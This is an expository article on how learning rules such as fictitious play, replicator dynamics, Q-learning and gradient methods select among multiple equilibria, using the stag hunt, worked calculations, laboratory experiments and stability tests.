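# How learning rules select equilibria in games, and how to choose them for markets and multi-agent systems

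## What it means for a learning rule to select an equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Two firms setting prices for the same product are playing a game, and so are ten programs bidding in one auction. Theorists usually predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and the payoffs then do not determine which one the players will reach. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. When the players are people or programs that adjust to experience, which equilibrium they reach depends in good part on their update rule (or learning rule), the procedure by which an agent changes its behaviour in response to what it observes.

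*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the standard definitions. A game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A strategy is a single action (a pure strategy) or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions (a mixed strategy). A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changed strategy alone would get a lower payoff. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, but his theorem does not limit how many it can have.

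### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, attached these payoffs to it:

| A hunter's payoff | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

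Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. Hunting stag then has an average payoff of 4p, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does. Stag is the better choice only if 4p > 3, which means p > 3/4.

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria. A hunter who switches alone loses 4 − 3 = 1 in the first and 3 − 0 = 3 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for stag with probability 3/4, which makes the other indifferent and gives each of them 3 on average.

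The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and some player more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. Against such an opponent, the average payoff is 2 for stag and 3 for hare. Comparing what each hunter would lose by deviating alone gives the same result, since the product of the two hunters' losses is 3 × 3 = 9 at the hare equilibrium and 1 × 1 = 1 at the stag equilibrium.

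The two criteria can agree. If a hare were worth 1, the threshold would fall from 3/4 to 1/4, and both criteria would favor stag. They both favor stag whenever a hare is worth less than 2.

Stag hunts also occur within other games. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. The pair meets again after each round with probability 0.6, and each player chooses between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy that cooperates until the other defects. Two trigger players earn 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 each. A defector who meets a trigger player earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, 4.5 in total, and leaves the trigger player with 1.5. Two defectors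 earn 2.5 each. The repeated game therefore has two strict equilibria, and trigger is the better choice only if the partner plays it with probability above 2/3. Firms that set prices against each other every day also play a repeated game, in which the role of stag can be played by collusion, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

Rationality alone does not determine which of the two equilibria players reach. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that a Nash equilibrium requires all players to expect the same equilibrium, and that neither being rational nor knowing that everyone else is rational ensures this. A hunter who hunts hare because he expects the other hunter to do the same, and is right, has made no error. They add that play in experiments is often much closer to an equilibrium after many rounds than in the first, which suggests that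 people reach it by learning.

### One equation, two procedures

A single equation with one unknown is enough to show why the procedure matters. Take a large population in which every member uses one of two options, A or B, and let x be the share using A. In each round every member looks at three members drawn at random and copies the majority. It ends up with A if all three use A, which has probability x³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). The new share is

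x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³.

Computer scientists call this rule 3-Majority and study it as a way for a network to reach agreement. *Consensus Time in 3-Majority and 2-Choices* (D'Archivio, 2026) gives an option's expected new share, for any number of options, as a(1 + a − γ), where a is the option's present share and γ is the sum of the squares of all the shares. With two options, γ = x² + (1 − x)², and the formula reduces to the same cubic.

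Copying the majority is also a learning rule for a game. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, model agents who see the actions of a few randomly drawn opponents and play a best response to that sample. If two players each get 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match, the best response to a sample of three is whatever the majority of the sample does. (In the stag hunt two stag hunters out of three fall short of the 3/4 threshold, so only a unanimous sample would do. The new share of stag hunters would be x³, and every start below 1 would end in hare.)

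A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. Under the majority rule, a share x is a fixed point if 3x² − 2x³ = x. Rearranging and factoring gives x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. These are also the equilibria of the matching game, with everyone on B at 0, an even split with equal payoffs at 1/2, and everyone on A at 1.

Suppose a quarter of the population starts on A. The share falls to 3(0.0625) − 2(0.015625) = 0.15625 after one round and about 0.066 after two, and it keeps shrinking towards 0. If the share starts at 0.4, it falls more slowly, to 3(0.16) − 2(0.064) = 0.352 after one round, but it also approaches 0.

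Newton's method, the textbook way to solve the same equation on paper, replaces a guess x by x − g(x)/g′(x), the point where the tangent to the curve g at x crosses zero. Here g(x) = 2x³ − 3x² + x and g′(x) = 6x² − 6x + 1. At x = 0.25, g is 0.09375 and g′ is −0.125, so the next guess is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is an exact solution at the opposite end from the one the copiers reach. At x = 0.4, g is 0.048 and g′ is −0.44, so the next guess is 0.4 + 0.109 = 0.509, and the one after that is 0.499994.

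| Step | Copying from 0.25 | Newton from 0.25 | Copying from 0.4 | Newton from 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 1 | 0.352 | 0.509 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.284 | 0.499994 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.500000 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.101 | 0.500000 |

Both procedures have the same three fixed points, but they differ in which of them are stable. A fixed point is stable if the dynamics stay close to it and return to it after any small enough push. Let u = x − 1/2 be the difference from the even split. One round of copying turns u into 1.5u − 2u³, so a small gap grows by about half each round, and the population never settles at 1/2 unless it starts there. One Newton step turns u into 8u³/(12u² − 1), which shrinks a gap of 0.1 to 0.009. Whether 1/2 is stable therefore depends on the procedure.

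The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the dynamics lead to it. Under copying, every start below 1/2 leads to 0 and every start above 1/2 leads to 1. Under Newton's method, the middle fixed point also has a basin, which contains every start within about 0.224 of 1/2. The start at 0.4 lies inside this basin and the start at 0.25 lies just outside. Real learning rules can also differ in how they divide the starting points into basins.

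Analysts use Newton's method and similar solvers to compute equilibria. A population of copiers doesn't run Newton's method, which requires knowing the slope of the whole population's response. If an analyst starts such a solver at the population's current share of 0.4, it will find a valid equilibrium, but not the one the population will reach.

The cubic describes a very large population. In a finite population, chance also moves the share, and near 1/2 it can decide the outcome. D'Archivio proves that the option with the larger initial share still wins with high probability if its lead is large compared with √(log n / n), where n is the number of members. For ten thousand members, that quantity is about three percentage points. The same paper covers a rule called 2-Choices, in which each member samples two others, copies them if they agree and otherwise keeps its current option. Its expected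 update is the same cubic, so different rules can have the same fixed points and basins in a large population.

### Selection by reasoning and selection by a process

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to settle equilibrium selection by reasoning alone. As van Damme describes their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, they wanted a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure and not on its history or setting. Players who all knew such a theory would expect the same equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten rank payoff dominance above risk dominance, so they select stag in the stag hunt. Van Damme does not find their arguments for this ranking fully convincing.

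For games larger than two-by-two, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through the tracing procedure. Each player starts with a prior belief about what the others will do, then reasons through a series of imaginary games that put weight t on the others' actual plans and 1 − t on the prior, with t rising from 0 to 1. Suppose hunter 1 initially thinks that hunter 2 will hunt stag with probability 0.9, and hunter 2 thinks that hunter 1 will do so with probability 0.5. At t = 0, hunter 1 plans stag (3.6 against 3) and hunter 2 plans hare (3 against 2). Because hunter 2 plans hare, the value of stag to hunter 1 is 3.6(1 − t), which drops below 3 at t = 1/6. Hunter 2 would not switch to stag until t = 1/2, even if hunter 1 still planned stag. Hunter 1 therefore switches first, and the procedure ends with both hunting hare.

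Nobody plays a round or observes anything while t rises, so this process only resembles learning. It also demands a lot of computation from the players. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The problem is therefore among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method for it.

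In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) replaced the earlier theory with one that no longer ranked payoff dominance first of the two criteria. He used the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, then selected the most probable one.

By then, van Damme and Hans Carlsson had made another argument for selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter sees the value of a hare with a little noise. A hunter who sees a value well below 0 hunts stag whatever the other does, and one who sees a value well above 4 hunts hare whatever the other does. Each knows this about the other, so the choice is also settled at slightly less extreme values, and the same reasoning repeats inwards from both ends. The two chains of reasoning meet where a hunter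 thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, which makes hunting stag worth 2 on average. Both should therefore hunt hare whenever a hare appears to be worth more than 2, as it does when its value is 3.

The other approach is to specify how agents revise their behaviour and work out where that process leads. Skyrms traces the two approaches to Hobbes and Hume, and complains that rational choice theory doesn't explain how a group of hare hunters would ever come to change its beliefs. He considers a large population whose members meet at random, and any dynamics in which actions that earn more than average become more common. The threshold of 3/4 is then the boundary between two basins. Stag hunting takes over if more than 3/4 of the population starts out hunting stag, and hare hunting takes over if less than 3/4 does, so the hare basin is three times as wide. Without chance shocks,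 no such process leads from all-hare to all-stag, but occasional mistakes can carry a population across the boundary.

Laboratory groups behave much like this. In the experiments that Skyrms reviews, stag is the most common choice in the first round. When subjects then play repeatedly with random partners, groups that start inside the stag basin almost always end up all hunting stag, and groups that start outside it end up hunting hare. A theory that predicts the same equilibrium for every group playing the game cannot account for both outcomes.

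Learning algorithms raise the same difficulty. In multi-agent policy-gradient methods, each agent adjusts its strategy's parameters in the direction that raises its own payoff. Theorists have shown that such agents converge to a stable Nash equilibrium once they are near it. As Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, this guarantee is local and does not establish which equilibrium the agents will come near.

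A designer can use this freedom to favour particular equilibria. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) construct a rule under which agents test their beliefs about one another. An agent whose belief passes explores less often when its own payoff is higher. They prove that, if the parameters are suitable and all agents use the same exploration rule, play concentrates in the long run on the approximate equilibria where the worst-off player gets the most. In the stag hunt, the worst-off player gets 4 when both players hunt stag and 3 at the other strict equilibrium, so this rule favours stag.

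## Writing down the update rule the agents follow

A description such as "each hunter does more of what has worked well" is too loose to predict anything. To turn it into learning dynamics, an analyst has to specify which numbers make up a hunter's current state (such as a belief about the other hunter or a probability of hunting stag), how the hunter uses them to pick an action, and how the result of the round changes them. The examples below start with either a 0.8 probability of hunting stag or a 0.8 belief that the other hunter will, and use a step size of 0.1 where the rule has one. At 0.8, stag is worth 3.2 on average and hare 3, so the examples start just above the 3/4 threshold, on the side that favors stag.

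### The standard rules

In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's probabilities, and plays a best response. The counts start from prior weights. A hunter with a weight of 4 on stag and 1 on hare believes the other hunter will choose stag with probability 4/5, so it hunts stag. If the other hunter then chooses hare, the weights become 4 and 2, the belief falls to 2/3, and the expected payoff from stag is only 2.67, so the hunter switches to hare. Fudenberg and Levine point out that this inference is sound if the opponent's probabilities never change, but they do change when the opponent is learning too.

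Best-response dynamics are the large-population version. A small fraction of the population is always switching to the current best response, so the share x of stag hunters follows

ẋ = BR(x) − x,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x, and BR(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If a tenth of the population revises at 0.8, the share rises to 0.8 + 0.1(1 − 0.8) = 0.82.

Under replicator dynamics, the share of action i grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average:

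ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

At a stag share of 0.8, the average payoff is 0.8(3.2) + 0.2(3) = 3.16. The stag share therefore grows at a rate of 0.8(3.2 − 3.16) = 0.032, and a step of 0.1 takes it to 0.8032. Imitation can produce this equation. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, note that agents who copy better-performing members need to know only the payoffs of the actions they encounter, and that an action nobody uses at the start can never appear.

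A single agent can do nearly the same thing with multiplicative weights. The agent multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηπᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 on stag become 4e^0.02 = 4.081 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.8032. A version called Exp3 works for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took. It divides that payoff by the probability of taking that action, to compensate for actions the agent seldom tries.

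Gradient rules move a strategy in the direction that raises the agent's own payoff. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, write projected gradient ascent as

x(t + 1) = Π[x(t) + η∇u(x(t))],

where ∇u is the slope of the payoff and Π replaces a point outside the allowed range by the nearest point inside it. A hunter who hunts stag with probability x, against another who does so with probability y, earns 4xy + 3(1 − x) on average. The slope in x is 4y − 3 = 0.2, so x goes to 0.82. (If a step led to 1.05, Π would return 1.)

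Policy-gradient agents apply the step to a parameter θ and compute their probabilities from it. With x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope in θ is x(1 − x)(4y − 3) = 0.032. The step raises θ from 1.3863 to 1.3895, and x only reaches 0.8005.

Softmax choice, which game theorists also call logit or log-linear choice, gives every action some probability:

P(i) = e^(βπᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βπⱼ).

With stag worth 3.2 and hare 3, the hunter chooses stag with probability 0.55 if β = 1 and 0.88 if β = 10. As β grows, the choice approaches an exact best response. Agents that apply softmax to fictitious-play beliefs follow stochastic fictitious play.

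Q-learning agents estimate what each action is worth without forming any belief about opponents. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the situation the agent sees (for a pricing program, perhaps the last round's prices), a the action it takes, r its payoff, s′ the next situation, α the step size and γ the weight on future payoffs. With a single situation and γ = 0, the rule becomes Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. An epsilon-greedy agent takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. Suppose a hunter rates stag at 3.2 and hare at 3, with ε = 0.1. It hunts stag with probability 0.95. If the other hunter does too, the stag estimate rises to 3.28. If the other hunts hare, the stag estimate falls to 2.88, below the estimate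 for hare. After that one round, the hunter usually chooses hare and tries stag only about one round in twenty.

The rules differ a good deal in what an agent has to see:

| What the agent observes | Rules it can follow |
| --- | --- |
| Its own payoff only | Q-learning, Exp3, policy gradient estimated from sampled payoffs |
| What its other actions would have earned, or the slope of its payoff | Multiplicative weights, exact gradient rules |
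| The others' actions, if it knows its own payoff table | Fictitious play, best response |
| The actions and payoffs of some other agents | Imitation leading to replicator dynamics |

Agents in the first row use own-action updating, and those in the second use counterfactual updating. This difference matters a great deal for pricing algorithms. An agent in the third row can work out the counterfactual payoffs for itself, but if it keeps a value for every combination of actions, the number of values grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations.

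### What a complete specification contains

Naming the rule leaves several things open. The Q-learning hunter needs six entries before anyone could simulate it:

| Element | What to state | The Q-learning hunter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | What the agent sees after a round | Its own payoff |
| Memory | What it carries forward | One estimate per action |
| Step size | How far one observation moves it, and whether this shrinks | 0.1, constant |
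| Timing | Who revises, and when | Both hunters, after every round |
| Exploration | How it tries actions that look worse | A random choice one round in ten |
| Starting values | Its initial beliefs, probabilities or estimates | 3.2 for stag, 3 for hare |

Memory alone can change a prediction. The Q-learning hunter switched after one hare choice, but a fictitious player who has seen 80 stag choices in 100 rounds needs seven hare choices in a row before its belief drops below 3/4. If it has seen 8,000 stag choices in 10,000 rounds, it needs 667.

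The size of an update also depends on how the strategy is written. The projected gradient step above treated the stag probability as a single number and reached 0.82. If the hunter instead stores both probabilities, (0.8, 0.2), the slopes are 3.2 and 3. The step then leads to (1.12, 0.5), and the nearest pair that sums to 1 is (0.81, 0.19), so the hunter moves half as far with the same step size. Payoff units matter too. A softmax rule with β = 1 for payoffs in dollars needs β = 0.01 for payoffs in cents to give the same probabilities.

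### From steps to a differential equation

Most theorems about learning concern equations in continuous time, while algorithms move in discrete steps. An algorithm's average step connects it to such an equation. Cross learning, one of the simplest reinforcement rules, is an example. It requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so we divide the stag hunt's by 4. After each round, the agent raises the probability of the action it took by the step size times the payoff times that probability's distance from 1. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and both hunters hunt stag with probability 0.8. A hunter who catches a stag raises that probability by 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02. One who catches a hare lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.06, and one who hunts stag alone doesn't change it. The first two events have probabilities 0.64 and 0.2, so the average change is 0.0128 − 0.012 = 0.0008. This is a quarter of the replicator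 step of 0.0032, because the payoffs are a quarter the size.

No single round resembles the equation, since the actual changes are 25 or 75 times the average one. But if the steps are small, many rounds pass before x moves far, and most of the chance variation cancels out. The mathematical tool for making this precise is stochastic approximation. In the form that Fudenberg and Levine give, the step-by-step process is

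x(n + 1) − x(n) = [F(x(n)) + U(n) + b(n)]/(n + 1),

where U(n) is noise with mean zero and bounded variance, and b(n) is an error that dies out. Under some further technical conditions, the long-run behaviour of this process matches that of ẋ = F(x). For stochastic fictitious play, it follows roughly that agents cannot settle at a point that is unstable under the equation.

The steps here shrink like 1/n, so each unit of time in the equation covers more rounds than the last. One unit takes the agents from round 100 to about round 272, and the next takes them to round 739. An equation may therefore correctly predict where a system ends up in the limit, even if the system gets nowhere near that point in practice. With a constant step size, the noise never dies out, and the equation is a good approximation only when the steps are small, and only for a limited time.

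Large steps can change the outcome. Suppose hunter 1 starts on stag and hunter 2 on hare, and each plays a best response to the other's last action. They swap actions every round, forever, and earn 1.5 each on average. If each hunter's probability of hunting stag instead follows the continuous best-response equation, hunter 1's probability falls from 1 while hunter 2's rises from 0. When hunter 1's probability reaches 3/4, hunter 2's is only 1/4. From then on, hare is the best response for both, so they end up hunting hare.

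Players' average behavior can also approach an equilibrium while they earn less than the equilibrium payoff. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players earn 1 each if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, with prior weights of 1 on A and √2 on B. Each expects the other to play B, so both play A. The weights are now 2 and 1.41, so each expects A and plays B. They keep switching actions together and earn 0 in every round. Yet the frequency of each action approaches one half, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, which would give each player an average of 1/2 per round.

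The usual measure of this kind of failure is regret, the total the best single action would have earned minus what the agent earned. A learning rule is no-regret if regret per round goes to zero. In this example, regret per round stays near 1/2, because either action, played every round, would have earned 1 about half the time. Stochastic fictitious play avoids this problem because an agent that randomizes enough does about as well as the best fixed action.

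A common mistake in modelling Q-learning is to write an equation that updates all estimates at the same speed. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent updates the estimate for the action it rates higher on average 19 times for every update of the other. The equation for the average step therefore has to weight each action's update by how often the agent plays that action. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which reduces the distortion from these unequal frequencies and provably converges in two-player, two-action games.

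### Finding out which rule existing agents follow

If the agents are programs, their owners can read the update rule from the code. An analyst has to infer the rule from behaviour when the agents are people or are built on language models, because nobody wrote a formula for how they respond to experience.

An experimenter can use the stag hunt to tell an own-action learner from a counterfactual learner by controlling the other hunter and comparing what the agent does after it hunts hare. Hare earns 3 whatever the other hunter does, so an own-action learner updates the same way whether the other went for stag or for hare. A counterfactual learner updates differently in the two cases, because stag would have earned 4 in the first and 0 in the second.

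Other distinctions are hard to see with two actions. Golman and Page show that best-response and replicator dynamics always move in the same direction in a symmetric two-action game. The stag share can only rise or fall, and both rules raise it exactly when stag pays more. The rules differ in speed (0.2 against 0.032 at a share of 0.8), but the analyst usually doesn't know the step size, and a different step size could produce the same speed. Precise data on speeds at many shares would distinguish the rules, since replicator dynamics slow down near the 3/4 threshold and best-response dynamics do not.

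A third action gives the rules room to disagree. Golman and Page use a game from experiments by Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl, with these payoffs:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

Everyone playing action 2 is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone playing action 3. If a third of the population starts on each action, the average payoffs to actions 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 40 and 43.3. Action 1 is the best response, so best-response dynamics shrink actions 2 and 3 equally fast. Under replicator dynamics, action 2 shrinks four times as fast as action 3, because its payoff is 4.4 below the population average and action 3's is only 1.1 below. How the population changes over time therefore shows which rule the agents follow. The final outcome usually would not, because in this game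 the two rules lead to different equilibria from only a small fraction of starting points.

For laboratory data, the standard approach is to fit a general formula that contains several rules as special cases. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed the best-known one. Each action j has a score A, its attraction, and the agent chooses by a rule such as softmax on the attractions. After each round,

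N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1,
Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼπⱼ(t)] / N(t),

where πⱼ(t) is what action j earned or would have earned, and wⱼ is 1 for the action taken and δ for the rest. N measures accumulated experience, while φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. With δ = 0 and ρ = 0, the agent simply accumulates the payoffs it received. With δ = 1 and ρ = φ, it behaves exactly like a fictitious player whose older observations count for less.

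A hunter with attractions of 3.2 for stag and 3 for hare, N = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and β = 1 chooses stag with probability 0.55. If it does and the other hunter chooses hare, its probability of choosing stag in the next round is 0.52 for δ = 0, 0.33 for δ = 0.5 and 0.18 for δ = 1, so a few rounds like this one provide a lot of information about δ.

Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three experimental data sets and used them to predict the rest. Their estimates were generally around 0.5 for δ and between about 0.8 and 1 for φ. The δ estimates mean that subjects gave forgone payoffs about half the weight of received ones. The data generally rejected both special cases, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Camerer and Ho's 1997 working paper, pure reinforcement often fitted the first part of the data better than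 belief models but predicted the second part worse.

A coordination experiment shows that learning models can predict play well, though their success may reveal little about the rule people follow. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested whether play would split at the boundary that fictitious play predicts. Subjects in groups of seven each chose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoff depended on their own number and the group's median. The game has two symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, with everyone choosing 3 (60 cents each per round) or everyone choosing 12 (112 cents). The best reply to a median of 7 is 5, to 5 is 4, and to 4 is 3. From a median of 8, best replies lead to 10, 11 and then 12. Of the ten groups, the five that started with a median below 7 all moved towards 3, and the five that started above 7 all moved towards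 12.

That is strong evidence for the boundary, but almost any learning rule puts it in the same place, so the spread of choices is better evidence about which rule subjects follow. Camerer, Ho and Chong point out in *Behavioural Game Theory* that late choices cluster more tightly around 12 than around 3, although missing by one costs 2 cents at either equilibrium. Belief learners respond to that 2-cent difference, so their choices should be equally spread around both. With δ = 0.5, choosing 12 reinforces it by 112 and its neighbour by only 55, a gap of 57, while at 3 the gap is 31. Subjects who learn this way would stay closer to 12, the better equilibrium, than to 3.

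Camerer and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts in this game and six others. They fitted each model to 70 percent of the subjects and forecast the choices of the rest. In a separate test, they used parameters from six games to forecast play in the seventh, then calculated how much subjects would have gained by best-responding to those forecasts.

| Model | Choices forecast correctly, this game | Choices forecast correctly, one set of parameters for all seven games | Change in earnings from using the forecasts, this game |
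| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 47% | 49% | +5.2% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 25% | 40% | +4.6% |
| Reinforcement | 45% | 46% | −9.4% |

The reinforcement model predicted far more choices correctly than fictitious play did, but acting on its predictions would have cost money because it underestimates how quickly people change strategy. Someone choosing a model should therefore test it on the decision it will be used for.

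Researchers disagree about how much such fitting can establish. Fudenberg and Levine cite work by Salmon (2001) as finding that experimental data have little power to tell learning models apart. But Camerer and colleagues cite the same work as finding that when a simpler rule generated the data, the fitted parameters usually reveal it. They also report that differences between individuals can lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, so a low estimate in those games doesn't necessarily mean that any player ignores forgone payoffs. Their estimates from 20 data sets are scattered across the range of possible rules, so it is risky to use parameters from one game in another without checking them.

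People may also change rules as they play. In *Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games*, players start with propensities to use various behavioural rules and shift towards those that have performed well. In an experiment with two 15-round runs of five-action games, the data supported this model, showed clear differences between individuals, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that everyone best-responds to the previous round. A rule fitted to the first few rounds may therefore not describe the same people later.

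## Checking whether learning settles, and at which equilibria it can

Two hunters who each best-respond to the other's last action can swap between stag and hare forever, although the game has two strict equilibria. An analyst therefore has to check that a learning rule settles before asking which equilibrium it selects. A short calculation at each fixed point shows whether the dynamics could stay there. Determining whether they get there is harder, and the answer depends on the type of game.

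### The local test

Near a fixed point, a smooth rule is almost linear. If a share x follows ẋ = f(x), a small gap between x and a fixed point x* grows at the rate f′(x*), so it shrinks when f′(x*) is negative. In the stag hunt, replicator dynamics for one large population are

ẋ = x(1 − x)(4x − 3),

and the slope of the right-hand side is −12x² + 14x − 3. That is −3 when everyone hunts hare, −1 when everyone hunts stag and +0.75 at the mixed equilibrium of 3/4. Both pure equilibria are stable and the mixed one is unstable. The first two slopes are minus the amounts a lone deviator would lose, so a small gap closes three times as fast near hare as near stag.

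With several variables, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each variable's rate of change with respect to each variable. Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of gaps from the fixed point in particular directions, and a complex eigenvalue means the gap also rotates. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one.

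If the two hunters learn separately and hunt stag with probabilities x and y, then ẋ = x(1 − x)(4y − 3), and ẏ is the same with x and y exchanged. At (3/4, 3/4) the Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 0.75 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.75. If both hunters become slightly more likely to hunt stag, they move further from this point. They return only if one probability rises and the other falls by exactly the same amount, so in practice the pair moves away. The equations have two more fixed points, where one hunter always hunts stag and the other always hunts hare. These are not equilibria of the game, and both are unstable, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the pair moves away after any small change.

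An algorithm with step size η multiplies the gap from equilibrium by 1 + ηλ each round, where λ is the eigenvalue, so stability requires |1 + ηλ| < 1. Near the hare equilibrium, the step size must therefore be below 2/3. If the largest real part of the eigenvalues in the continuous equation is exactly zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

Another test uses only the payoffs. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) gives a formula for an equilibrium's index, which is +1 or −1 in almost every symmetric two-player game. The formula adds a constant to make all payoffs positive, keeps only the rows and columns of the actions in use, and takes the sign of the determinant, reversing it if the number of actions in use is even. Adding 1 to the stag hunt's payoffs gives rows of (5, 1) and (4, 4), with determinant 16. The mixed equilibrium uses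 both actions, so its index is −1. The pure equilibria have index +1.

An equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every smooth rule that has the equilibria as fixed points and never moves against current payoffs. (Newton's method could settle at the middle fixed point of the copying example because it can move against current payoffs. From a share of 0.4, it raised the use of A although B had the higher payoff.) The indices in a game sum to +1, so this test rules out about half the equilibria when there are many. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, reviews experiments on games and markets with several equilibria and finds that they support the test. Du proves that in almost all symmetric two-player games, an equilibrium with index +1 is stable under some rule of this kind, though the agents may be using a different one.

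### Strict and mixed equilibria

At a strict equilibrium, each player's action beats the alternatives by a margin, so it remains best when the others' behaviour changes a little. A rule that shifts towards better-paying actions therefore leads back to the equilibrium. The exceptions are rules that react to something other than average payoffs. For example, when hunters best-respond to a sample of three opponents, the share of stag hunters goes from x to x³. This roughly triples any small gap between the share and 1, so the strict stag equilibrium is unstable.

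In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the actions it uses, so its own payoffs do not pull its probabilities back. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Let a and b be the gaps between their probabilities of heads and 1/2. Continuous gradient ascent gives ȧ = 4b and ḃ = −4a. The eigenvalues are ±4i, and the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. In discrete time, small differences between rules decide the outcome:

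| Rule | Distance from equilibrium after one round |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, step 0.1 | × 1.077 |
| Extra-gradient, step 0.1 | × 0.930 |
| Smoothed best response, β = 10, step 0.1 | × 1.345 |
| Smoothed best response, β = 10, step 0.01 | × 0.995 |

An extra-gradient player takes a trial step, then uses the slope there for its real step, which partly anticipates the rotation. Extra-gradient and the related "optimistic" methods converge in two-player zero-sum games generally, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. A smoothed best responder moves a fraction of the way towards its softmax choice at each step. In this game, it approaches the equilibrium only if that fraction is below 2/(1 + β²), which is about 0.02 for β = 10.

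In rock-paper-scissors, whether best-response dynamics settle also depends on the payoffs. According to *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012), if a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds, almost every starting point leads to a triangular cycle around the mixed equilibrium. Otherwise, every starting point leads to the equilibrium itself.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) works out which mixed equilibria agents can learn. A player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the Jacobian of the players' payoff slopes has zeros along its diagonal blocks, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must have a positive one. An equilibrium can therefore avoid instability only if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in matching pennies. Because players don't know how the others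 learn, the paper calls an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each player rescales its own gradient.

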